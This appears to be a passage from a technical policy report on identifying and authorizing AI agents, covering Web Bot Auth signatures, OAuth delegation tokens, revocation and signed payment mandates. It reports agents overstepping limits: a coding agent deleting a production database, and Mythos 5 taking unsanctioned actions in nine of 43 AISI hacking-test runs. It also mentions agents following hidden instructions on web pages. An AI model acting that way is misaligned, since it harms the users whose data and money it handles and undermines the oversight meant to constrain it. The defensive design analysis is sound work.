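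A bank can't use a few widely reported accidents to estimate how likely an agent is to misuse a customer's account. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collected 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, but nobody has counted the tasks those cases came from. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if there were a million tasks, and about one in 5.3 million if there were a billion. Cyera also sells products for controlling AI agents, so it benefits if the number of cases sounds alarming.

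Publicised cases aren't typical either. Lemkin and Crane were founders with a reason to complain in public. Yue's post had almost 10 million views, but her job made the story much more newsworthy than an ordinary user losing some emails. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet, and the Kiro outage became widely known only because employees spoke to a newspaper. The public record probably leaves out most accidents, but it also leaves out the far larger number of tasks that went well, so it's hard to tell whether agents are safer or more dangerous than it suggests.

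The reported incidents also leave out cases where restrictions worked. If Crane's token had been limited to domains, Railway would have refused the deletion, the agent would have reported an error, and nobody would have written an article about it. The incidents therefore can't show how often narrow permissions prevent harm or stop an agent from doing something its user wanted.

Lists of incidents can preserve early mistakes, too. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports "significant data loss" at PocketOS, although Railway recovered the data. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, placed at least two AI-related outages at Amazon in December, but the Financial Times had dated only the Kiro outage to that month and said the other was earlier. Combining lists would also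 require removing duplicates, since the PocketOS deletion appears in at least two.

AISI's test at least has a known number of attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. According to AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or about 3%. But these were hacking exercises with open internet access and disabled filters. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents had found accounts left by earlier ones. The rates are therefore very weak evidence of how an agent would behave on an everyday task such as paying an electricity bill.

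A better estimate would need a random sample of ordinary agent tasks, with a record of which permissions each agent held, which it used and whether its user had wanted the result. A survey asking companies whether an agent had ever exceeded its instructions would cost less, but it wouldn't measure how often this happens, because a company with 10,000 agents and one accident would give the same answer as a company with one agent that failed every day. Many companies also couldn't answer reliably, because when an agent uses an employee's credentials, its mistakes are logged under the employee's name.

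## How can an agent show a website who runs it?

When an agent uses its user's login, the website's records show only the user. The agent can show who runs it by signing its requests under Web Bot Auth, as ChatGPT Agent already does. The website can use the signature to identify the operator, but not to check whether the user authorised the request. It must also decide how to treat unsigned requests.

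### How Web Bot Auth works

A digital signature uses two matching keys. The operator signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to create them. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how this works for web requests.

The operator puts its public key in a file on its own website, usually at a standard location. When its agent asks the bank for a page, it adds three headers, which are lines of information sent with the request. One gives the address of the key file. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the signature's expiry time and the key to use. The third contains the signature. The bank fetches the key file, uses the key to check the signature, and keeps a copy of the key for later requests.

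Such a signature stops attackers from impersonating another agent. The attackers who posed as a well-known agent at an online marketplace only had to copy a line of text. They could have copied the address of that agent's key file just as easily, but they couldn't have produced a matching signature without the private key. If they had signed with their own key, the signature would have led the marketplace to their own address.

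Somebody could still copy a whole signature and reuse it. The agent has to sign the name of the website, so a signature made for the bank won't work at a shop. But if the agent signs only the name, the signature is valid for any request to the bank until it expires. For example, a thief could take the signature on a request for opening hours from a leaked log and attach it to a request to change a payee. The thief would also need the customer's session to make the change, but the request would appear to come from the operator's agent.

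Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and the one in their example lasts about three hours. An agent can also sign the page's address, the request type and a digest of the request's contents, which would stop the thief from reusing the signature for a different request. Their draft doesn't require this, so the bank should insist on it for payee changes.

A stolen private key is harder to deal with, because the draft provides no way to revoke it. The operator can only remove the matching public key from its file and wait for websites to fetch the new version. The sample file in the draft lets websites keep their copies for a day, so a thief could keep signing for that long.

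The check can also break if the bank can't reach the key file and has no saved copy of the key, because it then can't tell whether the signature is genuine. Meunier and Major say that such a failure is not evidence for or against the sender, and that the bank should keep any copy it already has. Otherwise, a bank that let in only signed agents could lock out all of an operator's users whenever the operator's website went down.

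### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows only that the sender holds the private key that matches a public key published at a certain address. If the address is on OpenAI's own domain, the bank can reasonably conclude that OpenAI vouches for the key. If somebody registered the domain yesterday, the signature only lets the bank recognise the same party next time.

The signer may not be the company whose AI is acting, either. Browserbase runs cloud browsers for other companies' AI applications, and its signature identifies Browserbase. Under the draft, the application's developer could add a second signature, but Meunier and Major state that even this would not express anybody's consent.

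For a search crawler, knowing the operator is often enough, because the operator decides what the crawler does. Lee, in *The age of agents*, points out that individual users now direct bots too. The bank can't tell from ChatGPT Agent's signature which of OpenAI's users sent it or what that user asked for. If a thief got into a customer's account and sent an agent there, the agent's signature would still be valid. The bank would need more, such as a token that names both the agent and the user.

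Browserbase goes too far when it says that signing will let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain that an AI model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that shows what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. For example, an agent that follows a hidden instruction on a web page will still sign its requests.

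Companies that check signatures seem to accept this. Akamai lets its customers allow, challenge, delay or block a bot after confirming its signature. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced that the company would keep checking whether Verified bots obey robots.txt and respond properly when told they have sent too many requests.

### Who signs so far

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. According to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, the IETF chartered a working group in October 2025 and expected to have specifications ready for review by the end of April 2026. *Web Bot Auth*, on specification.website, reports that the group adopted its first document only in September.

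Companies haven't waited for the final version. Cloudflare, Akamai, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel can all check signatures, and Google has been experimenting with signing. Romm and Hufnagel write in Cloudflare's *To build a better Internet in the age of AI* that every AI bot should eventually identify itself cryptographically.

Most agent traffic still seems to be unsigned. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, attributed 47.6% of the agent traffic it saw in June 2026 to Comet, 20.8% to Claude, 16.5% to Atlas and 7.0% to ChatGPT Agent (Le Hegaret, 2026, *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*). Wang and colleagues found that Comet and Atlas didn't take part in Web Bot Auth, so about 64% of that traffic was probably unsigned.

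Meta's Muse has since overtaken them and now sends most of the agent requests that HUMAN Security sees, according to Southern (2026) in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October without announcing it, but that few carried a signature by the end of the month.

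These shares cover only agents that HUMAN Security recognised. Detection systems can count only traffic that identifies itself or matches a known pattern (Fortune, 2026), so the true share of agent requests with a signature is probably lower than these figures suggest.

### What a missing signature means

A valid signature identifies an agent, but Meunier and Major write that a website that sees no signature "has learned nothing about the sender". People's browsers don't sign requests, and neither do most agents or any attacker who wants to pass for a customer.

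That is nearly true when few agents sign their requests, but less so when most do. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 requests to change a payee, 90,000 from people and 10,000 from software. As in the earlier example, 0.1% of the people's requests and 1% of the software's are unauthorised, which is 90 requests from people and 100 from software. Suppose also that only authorised agents sign. The table compares signing rates of 7%, which was ChatGPT Agent's share of agent traffic in June, and 95%.

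| | 7% of authorised agent requests signed | 95% signed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned requests | 99,307 | 90,595 |
| Share of unsigned requests sent by software | 9.4% | 0.7% |
| Share of unsigned requests that are unauthorised | 0.19% | 0.21% |
| Unauthorised share of unsigned requests known to come from software | 1.1% | 17% |

At the higher signing rate, the bank is much better at guessing who is human, and it can be fairly confident that an unsigned request came from a person. But an unsigned request is slightly more likely to be unauthorised than at the lower rate, because more honest agents now sign their requests while the thieves still don't.

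A missing signature becomes useful when the bank has other evidence that the sender is software, such as a pointer that jumps between buttons. At a signing rate of 7%, about 1% of unsigned requests from software are unauthorised, the same as for software in general. At 95%, the figure is 17%, so a missing signature is a good reason to ask for more proof. The calculation understates the risk from signed agents, because an attacker could hijack one.

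A missing signature can also expose an impostor, even if very few operators sign. If one operator announces that it signs every request, a website can reject any unsigned request that uses the name of that operator's agent. The marketplace could have turned away every fake visit this way. It can't do this for an agent like Muse while Meta signs only some of its requests.

The bank shouldn't turn either result into a general rule. If it refused all unsigned requests, it would lock out nearly every human customer. If it trusted them because most came from people, agents would have a reason to stop signing, and the share of software in the unsigned group would rise again. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises organisations to check the evidence an agent provides and to limit important actions with measures such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the customer, which still work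 when the agent provides no evidence.

### When signing is worthwhile for the agent

An operator gains from signing only if websites treat its agent better as a result. Let u be the chance that an agent completes a task without a signature, v the chance with one, V the value of the task and c the cost of signing. Signing is worthwhile when

(v − u)V > c.

Signing takes very little computing, so whether it helps an agent depends mostly on whether v is larger than u. Chen and colleagues found that about one in five popular sites refused a visitor that identified itself as an AI agent. If the same sites refused signed agents, v would be about 80%. Signing would then raise the share of sites open to a cloud agent by 30 percentage points if half of all sites had been blocking it for looking unusual. An agent in the customer's own browser, which almost every site lets in, would lose access to nearly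 20% of sites by signing.

Therefore, the harder an agent is to detect, the less reason it has to sign, although these are the agents that websites most need help identifying. Browserbase, whose browsers run in the cloud, says it signs to get its customers' agents into more sites. Operators can also choose to sign only on sites that welcome their agents, which makes a missing signature even harder to interpret.

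Websites could change this by offering signed agents benefits, such as a higher rate limit or a quicker way to get information. They could also make access harder for unsigned visitors, but this would affect people too. The draft offers a more precise option, in which a website refuses a request and then asks for a signature. A shop could leave its product pages open to everybody and ask for a signature only when a visitor looks automated and tries to place a large order. But a human customer who looked automated couldn't supply one, so the shop would need to offer another way to continue.

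Signing also protects an operator's reputation. If attackers regularly use an agent's name, websites may block that name, and only a signature would let the genuine agent back in.

### Cloudflare's plan to identify the user as well

In Cloudflare's position paper *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (5 November 2026), Bryan Becker proposes going beyond signatures. The paper deals mainly with agents that run in an operator's cloud, where the agent is visible to the website but its user no longer is.

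The paper rests on what Becker calls the Intermediation Principle. The business relationship between a user and a website should continue when an agent comes between them, and so should everyone's security responsibilities. Rijo explains that websites should therefore be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who sends an agent, just as if that user had visited in person. They should also be able to hold the agent and its operator accountable, because an agent can do things no person could.

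Under the principle, a bank would still treat a customer as a customer when an agent does the typing, and would still have to check before changing a payee. The principle is less clear about advertising. A newspaper might argue that its relationship with readers includes showing them advertisements, while a reader might reply that readers never had to look at them. Cloudflare's customers are mostly websites, and Becker argues that websites bear the burden of nearly all the 14 problems the paper lists.

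Becker argues that new tools are needed because websites will lose the option of blocking agents. A site could once refuse visitors who used a VPN and ask them to switch it off, but this stops working when most traffic comes from agents. Becker doesn't say when that will be, and the available figures differ. Le Hegaret reports that AI made up 1.7% of requests on DataDome's network in June 2026, up 82% in a year. At that rate, AI would take between five and six years to reach half of requests. But Cloudflare saw daily requests from AI agents grow by more than 1,700% in the year to September.

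The paper also sets out a four-level scale of user identity. A scale makes sense because websites need to know more about the user for some tasks than for others. A bank can tell an agent its opening hours without knowing anything about the user, but before it changes a payee, it needs to know that the agent acts for the account holder.

Cloudflare has announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take this work to standards bodies, including the IETF, but it hasn't named the members. Support from Meta and OpenAI would matter most, since the paper's two examples of personal agents are Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Meanwhile, Cloudflare offers its own customers tools such as the Hashed User ID.

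### Proving that a person is present

The opposite approach is for people to prove they are people. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed this in 2024 in *Personhood credentials*. An issuer, such as a government, would check that somebody is a real person and give them one credential. The person could then prove to a website that they hold a credential without revealing who they are. Each site would see a different pseudonym, so the sites and the issuer couldn't link a person's visits across sites even if they worked together.

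The idea and its best-known version, World ID, are both older than the paper. World ID launched in 2023 and uses a device that scans a person's irises to check that they haven't enrolled before. It had enrolled more than ten million people by 2025, although regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop scanning in 2024. The European Union requires its member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These wallets prove facts about a person, such as their age, and a government could use them to issue something like a personhood credential. Otsuka and colleagues note that the wallets are for citizens, not agents.

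However, a person can hand a credential to an agent. The website would then receive a valid proof from a real person's phone, while software did everything else. A face scan at the time of use would make it harder to sell the credential to a stranger, but the scan would show only that a person was present at that moment. The owner could pass it and then let an agent take over the session.

Personhood credentials can still help a website limit how many accounts one person or agent opens. The agent with 20 throwaway accounts on a forum would need credentials from 20 different people. If credentials cost $30 each on a black market, the accounts would cost $600 instead of almost nothing. Adler and colleagues also suggest that people could use their credentials to vouch for their agents, which would show that a person is behind the agent, whether or not that person is at the keyboard.

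They would help the bank much less, because it already knows who its customers are and rarely has trouble counting them. A thief is also a person and could have a genuine credential. The bank would need proof that this particular customer approved the new account number.

Cloudflare questions whether websites need to know that a visitor is human. In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'*, it sees "no meaningful difference" between an AI assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books them by hand. It would prefer visitors to prove that they behave well without proving who they are, which anonymous credentials are designed to allow. That works for a site that mainly wants to prevent overuse, but a ticket seller might still care if agents buy every seat in the first second.

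### Gatekeeping, privacy and small operators

Critics of Web Bot Auth worry that Cloudflare will decide which agents can use the web. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports signatures but objects to how Cloudflare uses them. In 2025, an operator had to apply to join Cloudflare's list of trusted bots and agents, follow its policies and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removed agents that became inactive. A new agent could therefore have a valid signature and still lack the approval that many websites rely on.

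In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Cloudflare replies that anybody can implement the standards and that it is "one option, not the whole stack". This is a good defence of the protocol, since any website can fetch a key and check a signature without asking Cloudflare, and several competitors do this for their customers. But it doesn't answer Nemethi's complaint about the list. Many websites behind Cloudflare's network will keep its default settings, and an operator that Cloudflare leaves off its list may have to persuade those sites' owners one at a time.

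Identifying agents could compromise the privacy of the people who use them. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of somebody who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That request would reveal much more than a list of the airline websites the person had visited. If agents carried identifiers that websites could compare, a company might combine many such requests into a detailed picture of one person's life.

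Web Bot Auth avoids the worst of this if an operator has many users. Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to individual people, and a signature shared by all of ChatGPT Agent's users reveals very little about any of them. The risk grows when websites also ask who the user is, as Cloudflare's coalition wants to make possible. Flanagan notes that an agent can prove it has permission for an action without necessarily revealing who gave that permission. The anonymous design by Rescorla and Barnes hides the agent's identity too.

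The advice about keys doesn't help somebody who runs a personal agent at home. If that person signs with a key on their own domain, every website receives an identifier tied to one human being, and unlike a cookie, it is the same on every site. Changing the key wouldn't help, because websites identify the signer by the address where the key is published. The person could use a different address for each site, but would then start with no reputation on any of them.

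Small operators also worry about cost and reputation. Meunier and Major say their design is meant for small agents as well as large ones. It is cheaper than the main alternative, which is to have websites recognise an operator by its network addresses, because that may require the operator to buy its own block of addresses. A signature needs only a key and a web page to publish it on.

Reputation is a harder problem because attackers can publish keys just as easily. Friedman and Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that when people can easily take a new name, a community has to distrust newcomers, because otherwise anyone who misbehaves could start again. Websites have the same reason to distrust a new agent's key. They could give every unknown signer a low rate limit and raise it after good behaviour, which would let a small operator earn trust without anybody's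 approval. Earning trust this way would still be slower than joining a large operator's service, because websites already know that operator's signature.

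## How can a person give an agent only part of their authority?

A bank can use a signature to identify the company that runs an agent, but not the customer who sent it or what that customer allowed. Under OAuth, the bank can give the agent its own short-lived access token, which identifies both the customer and the agent and lists what the agent may do. This works well when one agent uses one service that checks every part of the token, but less well when agents pass work to each other. It fails open when a service ignores the agent's identity or when the agent can also use the customer's browser.

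### Impersonation and delegation

Suppose a customer wants an agent to keep their list of payees up to date. The bank could give the agent either of these tokens.

| Field | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (the customer) | customer-456 | customer-456 |
| `act` (the agent) | absent | payee-agent |
| `scope` (permitted actions) | read, write, delete, pay | read, write |
| `exp` (expiry) | 30 days after issue | 10 minutes after issue |

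The bank signs the token, so the agent can't add `pay` to the scope or remove its own name.

The impersonation token makes the agent look like the customer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) notes that such a token can also have a narrow scope and a short life. These limits would reduce the damage an agent could do, but the bank's log would still show only the customer.

Delegation still seems uncommon. Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. A shared key can be even worse for record-keeping than a customer's login, because the log may not show which person sent the agent.

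### From the customer's consent to the bank's check

An app that already has a token for the customer can swap it for a narrower one that also names the agent. This is called token exchange. For the payee agent, it could work like this:

1. The customer opens an assistant app, which sends them to the bank's own login page. They log in and approve the app's request.
2. The bank's authorization server, which issues tokens, gives the app a token that represents the customer.
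3. The app sends this token back to the server, along with another that identifies the agent. It asks for a new token that covers only `read` and `write` and works only with the bank's payee service.
4. The server checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for this customer. It then issues a token that names them both.
5. The agent sends the new token to the payee service with its request.
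6. The payee service checks the token's signature and expiry time, and that the server issued it for this service. It then checks that the customer may make the change, that the scope covers it, and that the bank allows this agent to make it for this customer.

Step 3 can go wrong without anyone noticing. Jones and colleagues explain that if the app leaves out the agent's token, the server can issue only an impersonation token, not a delegation token. A programmer's omission would then make the agent look like the customer. The bank can prevent this by refusing any exchange that doesn't identify an agent. It should also check which app is asking, because otherwise a thief could exchange one stolen token for others.

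Another weakness is in step 1, where the customer approves the app but may never learn which agent will do the work. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed including the agent's identifier in the app's first request. The consent screen should then show the app, the agent and the permissions. After the customer agrees, the server gives the app a short-lived code tied to that agent. The app must also present the agent's own credential to exchange the code for a token, so a different agent can't collect the token. However, under the proposal the server "may" show a consent screen, so the bank would have to make the screen compulsory.

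*OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) calls for tokens tied to the sender, so that a thief can't use a token just by copying it. The usual method is to tie the token to a cryptographic key that the agent must prove it holds each time it uses the token.

### Working out what the agent may do

An agent should be able to do something only if the customer can do it, the customer has granted it, and the bank's policy allows that agent to do it. If U, G and P are these three sets of permissions, the agent's effective permissions are

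E = U ∩ G ∩ P,

where ∩ keeps only what the sets have in common. For the payee agent, this gives

{read, write, delete, pay} ∩ {read, write} ∩ {read, write, pay} = {read, write}.

The agent can't pay anyone, because the customer didn't grant that permission, even though the bank's policy would have allowed it.

The rule can fail open if one of the sets is missing. Suppose a bug leaves the token's scope blank. If the bank's code treats a blank scope as "no restriction", the agent gets every permission that U and P share, {read, write, pay}, and can send money without the customer's agreement. If the code treats a blank scope as an empty set, the agent can do nothing, and somebody will probably report the bug.

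McGuinness (2026) warns in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that a service checking only the customer's permissions is open to the confused deputy problem, because an agent can exploit rights that the customer holds but never meant the agent to use. He recommends that services check the customer and the agent as a pair.

The bank should also work out E at each request. If the customer shares the account with a business partner and loses the right to edit payees, U shrinks to {read}, and so should E, but a token the bank issued that morning would still list `write`.

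For amounts of money, the lowest limit applies. If the customer can pay up to $5,000 a day, the customer's bank allows agents $500, and the customer grants the agent $200, the agent can spend $200. But Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Authority* that two requests can defeat a limit if they arrive together and both read the same balance. An agent with $200 left could send two payments of $150 at once, and both might go through. The system they describe, developed by their company ChainIT, avoids this by reserving the money before it approves a payment.

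### When one agent passes work to another

The payee agent might ask a second agent, an account checker, to look up whether the saved account numbers are still valid. The checker needs to read the list but not change it, so its token could look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "customer-456",
  "scope": "read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "account-checker",
    "act": { "sub": "payee-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` names the agent making the request, and the inner one names the agent that passed on the work. If G₀ is what the customer granted, G₁ is what the payee agent passed on and G₂ is what the checker passes on in turn, then

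G₀ ⊇ G₁ ⊇ G₂,

so each set contains the next. Here G₀ is {read, write} and G₁ is {read}, so the checker can't give a third agent permission to write, although the customer and the payee agent both have it. McGuinness makes this a requirement when an agent exchanges one access token for another.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the login standards group OpenID Foundation, compares two ways of enforcing limits on an agent's authority. With token exchange, the agent asks the server for a narrower token at each step, which keeps the server in control but makes every step slower. With tokens called Macaroons and Biscuits, the agent can add restrictions without contacting the server.

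Macaroons do this with a keyed hash, a function that combines a secret with some text to produce a code that nobody can work backwards from. The token's current signature serves as the secret. When an agent adds a restriction c, such as "read only", it computes

new signature = HMAC(old signature, c)

and passes on only the new signature. The checker can add further restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove "read only", because it would need the old signature. The bank knows the original secret, so it can repeat the calculation and check the result.

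Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that this kind of cryptography stops permissions from growing as agents pass them on, even when an AI model chooses the scope. The model can still choose badly within that limit. For example, the payee agent could give the checker both `read` and `write`.

The bank may also want to know how a request reached it. Under the token exchange standard, a service deciding on access must consider only the customer and the current agent. Earlier agents in the chain are listed only for information, and McGuinness warns that a service can't treat their names as independently verified. If the last server in the chain is dishonest or compromised, it can invent the list of earlier agents.

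*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli, 2026) proposes common rules for preserving and checking the chain, including versions that hide part of it for privacy. In *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026), each agent signs its own step, so a server could no longer invent a step by an agent whose key it doesn't have. But a signed chain shows only who took part, not whether each agent understood its instructions.

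If a chain is too long for a server to process, McGuinness's main proposal requires the server to reject the request instead of cutting names from the chain. It also forbids a server from dropping the `act` field when it issues a new token. Both rules fail closed, since a token that lost its whole chain would appear to come from the customer.

### Cancelling the agent's authority

When the customer cancels the payee agent's access, the account checker should lose its access too. Token exchange doesn't guarantee this. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one, so the new token may still work after the old one is cancelled.

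Many services verify a token's signature themselves without contacting the server that issued it, so they don't detect that the customer has cancelled the token. Suppose an agent gets a one-hour token at 11:55 to read a customer's payee list, and the customer cancels it at noon. The agent can keep reading the list until 12:55. If the issuing server doesn't check for cancellations when it exchanges tokens, the agent could use its token at 12:54 to get a new one-hour token for another agent, which would last until 13:54.

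The bank can prevent the extra hour by checking the customer's original grant at every exchange and never letting a new token outlast the one it came from. It can also issue tokens that expire sooner. One example token in the token exchange standard lasts 60 seconds, which would let the checker keep its access for at most a minute after cancellation. But agents would then have to contact the server far more often and would depend on it more.

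For sensitive actions, McGuinness recommends combining short token lifetimes with a live check, in which the service queries the server to confirm that the token is still valid. The bank could skip the live check when an agent reads the payee list and require it before the agent changes the list. The service then needs a rule for when it can't reach the server.

South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. A token that allows only three payee changes caps the damage even if notice of its cancellation arrives late. A limit on uses suits agents better than a time limit alone because an agent can do a lot in ten minutes.

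Cancellation is harder to define when two agents share a helper. If the payee agent and a budgeting agent both use the account checker, cancelling the payee agent shouldn't necessarily break the budgeting agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that removes only the cancelled link and lets the helper keep its access while another valid path remains. This is sensible, but it may surprise a customer who thinks the checker has lost its access. The bank would need to show customers which helpers still have access, and through which agent.

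### What a service does when the agent's name is missing

When a token has no `act` field, the customer may be making the request in person. But an agent may also be using the customer's own token, an older server may not have added the field, or a server in the chain may have removed it. The service can't distinguish these cases using only the token. If it treats every such request as coming from the customer, it fails open.

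Even a correct token can cause this problem at an older service. Most of these tokens use the JSON Web Token (JWT) format. Under its rules, services must ignore fields they don't understand unless a particular application requires them. A payee service designed without agents in mind would read `sub`, skip the `act` field that identifies the agent, and treat the request as the customer's.

The scope would still protect the customer if the service checks it, so the bank should put the agent's limits in fields that older services already enforce, and not rely on every service looking up what `payee-agent` may do. The bank could also address the token to a new service that supports `act`. JWT services must reject a token addressed to a different recipient, so an older service would fail closed by refusing it.

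McGuinness's proposal deals with missing names more thoroughly than the token exchange standard does. A service can announce that requests from agents must include a valid `act` field, and it must then refuse any request that lacks one if it recognises that the request comes from an agent. If the field is present but doesn't state what kind of party the agent is, a service with separate rules for AI agents should apply its stricter rules for unknown parties.

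But the proposal also lets services keep their old rules for tokens without an `act` field while they switch over. Even a service that requires the field for agents doesn't have to require it for customers acting in person. An agent using the customer's own token therefore gets through unless the service recognises it some other way, which brings back the problems of detecting agents.

The bank can close this gap by giving agents a separate API that refuses every token without an `act` field, while customers use the website. This rule would be too strict if the API also served the bank's own mobile app, so the app would need a separate address.

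The bank could test the payee service by sending it four otherwise identical requests: one with a valid agent, one with no `act` field, one with an unknown agent and one with an agent whose permission the customer has cancelled. If the API is meant only for agents, the service should accept only the first. The bank should run the same test on every older service that accepts these tokens.

### Where the proposals stand

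Token exchange is an established IETF standard, but most of the work on agents is at an earlier stage. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so a draft doesn't necessarily have the organisation's support. Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft expired in February 2026 and Kumar's expired in August, while McGuinness's main draft was due to expire on 1 November unless he renewed it. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several existing OAuth extensions, including ones for evidence of consent and for chains of agents.

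Researchers had already proposed "authenticated delegation", which Zhou and Zhang summarise as using identity protocols to link users, agents and permissions. In an early version from January 2025, South and colleagues proposed separate tokens for the user and the agent, plus a delegation token that links the two and sets limits. South's broader October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation concludes that OAuth already works well when one company controls both the agent and the services, but may fall short when agents cross company boundaries or work while the user is away. Otsuka and colleagues similarly found in April 2026 that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but not chains.

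NIST is working on guidance for companies. Booth and colleagues proposed a project that would link each agent to a specific user and record the agent's actions under its own identity. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference listing, reports that their concept paper received more than 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration project as planned. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. It has also begun a series of articles on agent identity, including Fisher (2026), *Back to the Future*, and Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

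The table shows what each proposal adds, and what the bank should check before it relies on one.

| Proposal | What it adds | Status | What happens if the agent isn't named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The `act` field and chains of agents | IETF standard | The server can issue only an impersonation token |
| Authenticated delegation | A token that links separate user and agent identities | Research proposal | The user's token alone looks like the user, so the service must demand the delegation token |
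| OpenID Foundation paper | The case for ending impersonation, and a list of unsolved problems | Published October 2025 | It recommends naming both parties but leaves enforcement to other standards |
| Senarath and Dissanayaka | The agent's name in the request for consent | Draft, expired February 2026 | New tokens must name the agent, but the service may still accept older ones |
| McGuinness | The type of agent, and rules for services | Draft, due to expire November 2026 | The service can refuse, but may keep its old rules while it switches over |
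| NIST project | Worked examples for companies | Planned | No rule yet |
| Agent Payments Protocol | A signed record of what the user approved | Launched by Google in 2025 | A purchase with no record may look like the user's own |

### Signed payment mandates

A token with the `pay` permission shows a shop that an agent may spend the customer's money, but not what the customer wanted to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a signed record called a mandate. As South describes it, the customer's instruction, such as "buy black ink for my printer for up to $40", becomes an Intent Mandate. When the agent finds a suitable cartridge, the customer approves the purchase by signing a Cart Mandate. If the customer has authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself, provided the purchase meets the conditions exactly.

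If the agent orders ten cartridges instead of one, the shop, the bank and the customer can compare the order with the mandates. This would help settle disputed purchases.

The record is useful only if it covers the details that matter. Blackburn and colleagues propose that the customer approve a digest, a short code computed from the payer, recipient, amount and other details. Changing any of those details would produce a different digest, so the approval would no longer match. Similarly, European payment law already requires the authentication code for an online payment to be specific to the amount and the recipient.

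A bank could use the same method for payee changes. The customer's phone would show the new account number and sign a digest of it, so an agent that later substituted another number would have no valid approval. But if the number came from a fraudster's email, the customer might still approve it, and the signature would be valid.

A shop that accepts ordinary card payments may process an agent's order without a mandate, because it can't tell that an agent placed it. Requiring a mandate for every payment would stop this, but it would also turn away every customer whose software doesn't support AP2. A bank could instead require approval of the exact payment only above a certain amount, whether a person or an agent seems to be paying.

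### What a narrow token can't prevent

Most scopes are too coarse for what people want. A customer may want an agent to correct the electricity company's account number, but a `write` scope lets it change the landlord's too. Zhou and Zhang note that two leading protocols for agents, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, standardise only coarse scopes. PocketOS's agent could delete a database because PocketOS's hosting provider didn't offer a token just for managing domains.

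Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 IETF standard, extends OAuth with finer permissions. It lets an app ask for permission to make one payment of a stated amount to a named recipient. This suits an electricity bill, where the customer knows the details in advance, but it is harder to use when the agent discovers what it needs along the way. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, but neither they nor the other proposals answer this.

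Very detailed permissions also create more requests for people to approve. South gives the example of an agent told to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks. The agent could make hundreds of changes within seconds, and if it had to ask about each one, its user would probably start approving requests without reading them. South doesn't measure this, but research on phone apps supports the concern. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of people paid attention to an app's permissions when they installed it, and only 3% of those surveyed online correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. At the time, Android showed all of an app's permissions at once before installation, much as a consent screen for an agent might.

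South suggests setting limits in advance and asking the user only about unusual actions. If an agent makes 300 changes and 2% of them are unusual, its user gets six requests instead of 300. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that asking a person for approval on a separate device can keep up with autonomous agents. Six requests may be manageable for one task, but a user with 50 such tasks a day would get 300. The limits therefore must let the agent do most of its work safely without asking.

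An AI model could also translate an instruction such as "help me with the report, but don't access confidential data" into exact permissions, which ordinary software would then enforce, as South proposes. The software would enforce those permissions reliably, but the model might get them wrong. If it failed to recognise a salary spreadsheet as confidential, the software would let the agent open it.

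Even a perfectly narrow permission can allow wrong actions. An agent that may pay the electricity company up to $150 can pay the same bill twice in different months, or pay a bill the customer meant to dispute. Zhou and Zhang also point out that an agent can often reach a goal in several ways, and permission for one may not cover another. An assistant preparing a report could process the records on the company's own computers or send them to an outside service. The report might look the same either way, but using the outside service would disclose the records to another company.

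Zhou and Zhang recommend testing both what an agent does and what unauthorised actions it could still have taken. Suppose an agent with permission to delete payees completes 1,000 tasks without deleting any. This is encouraging evidence about its behaviour, but a hidden instruction on the next web page it reads could still lead it to delete the whole list.

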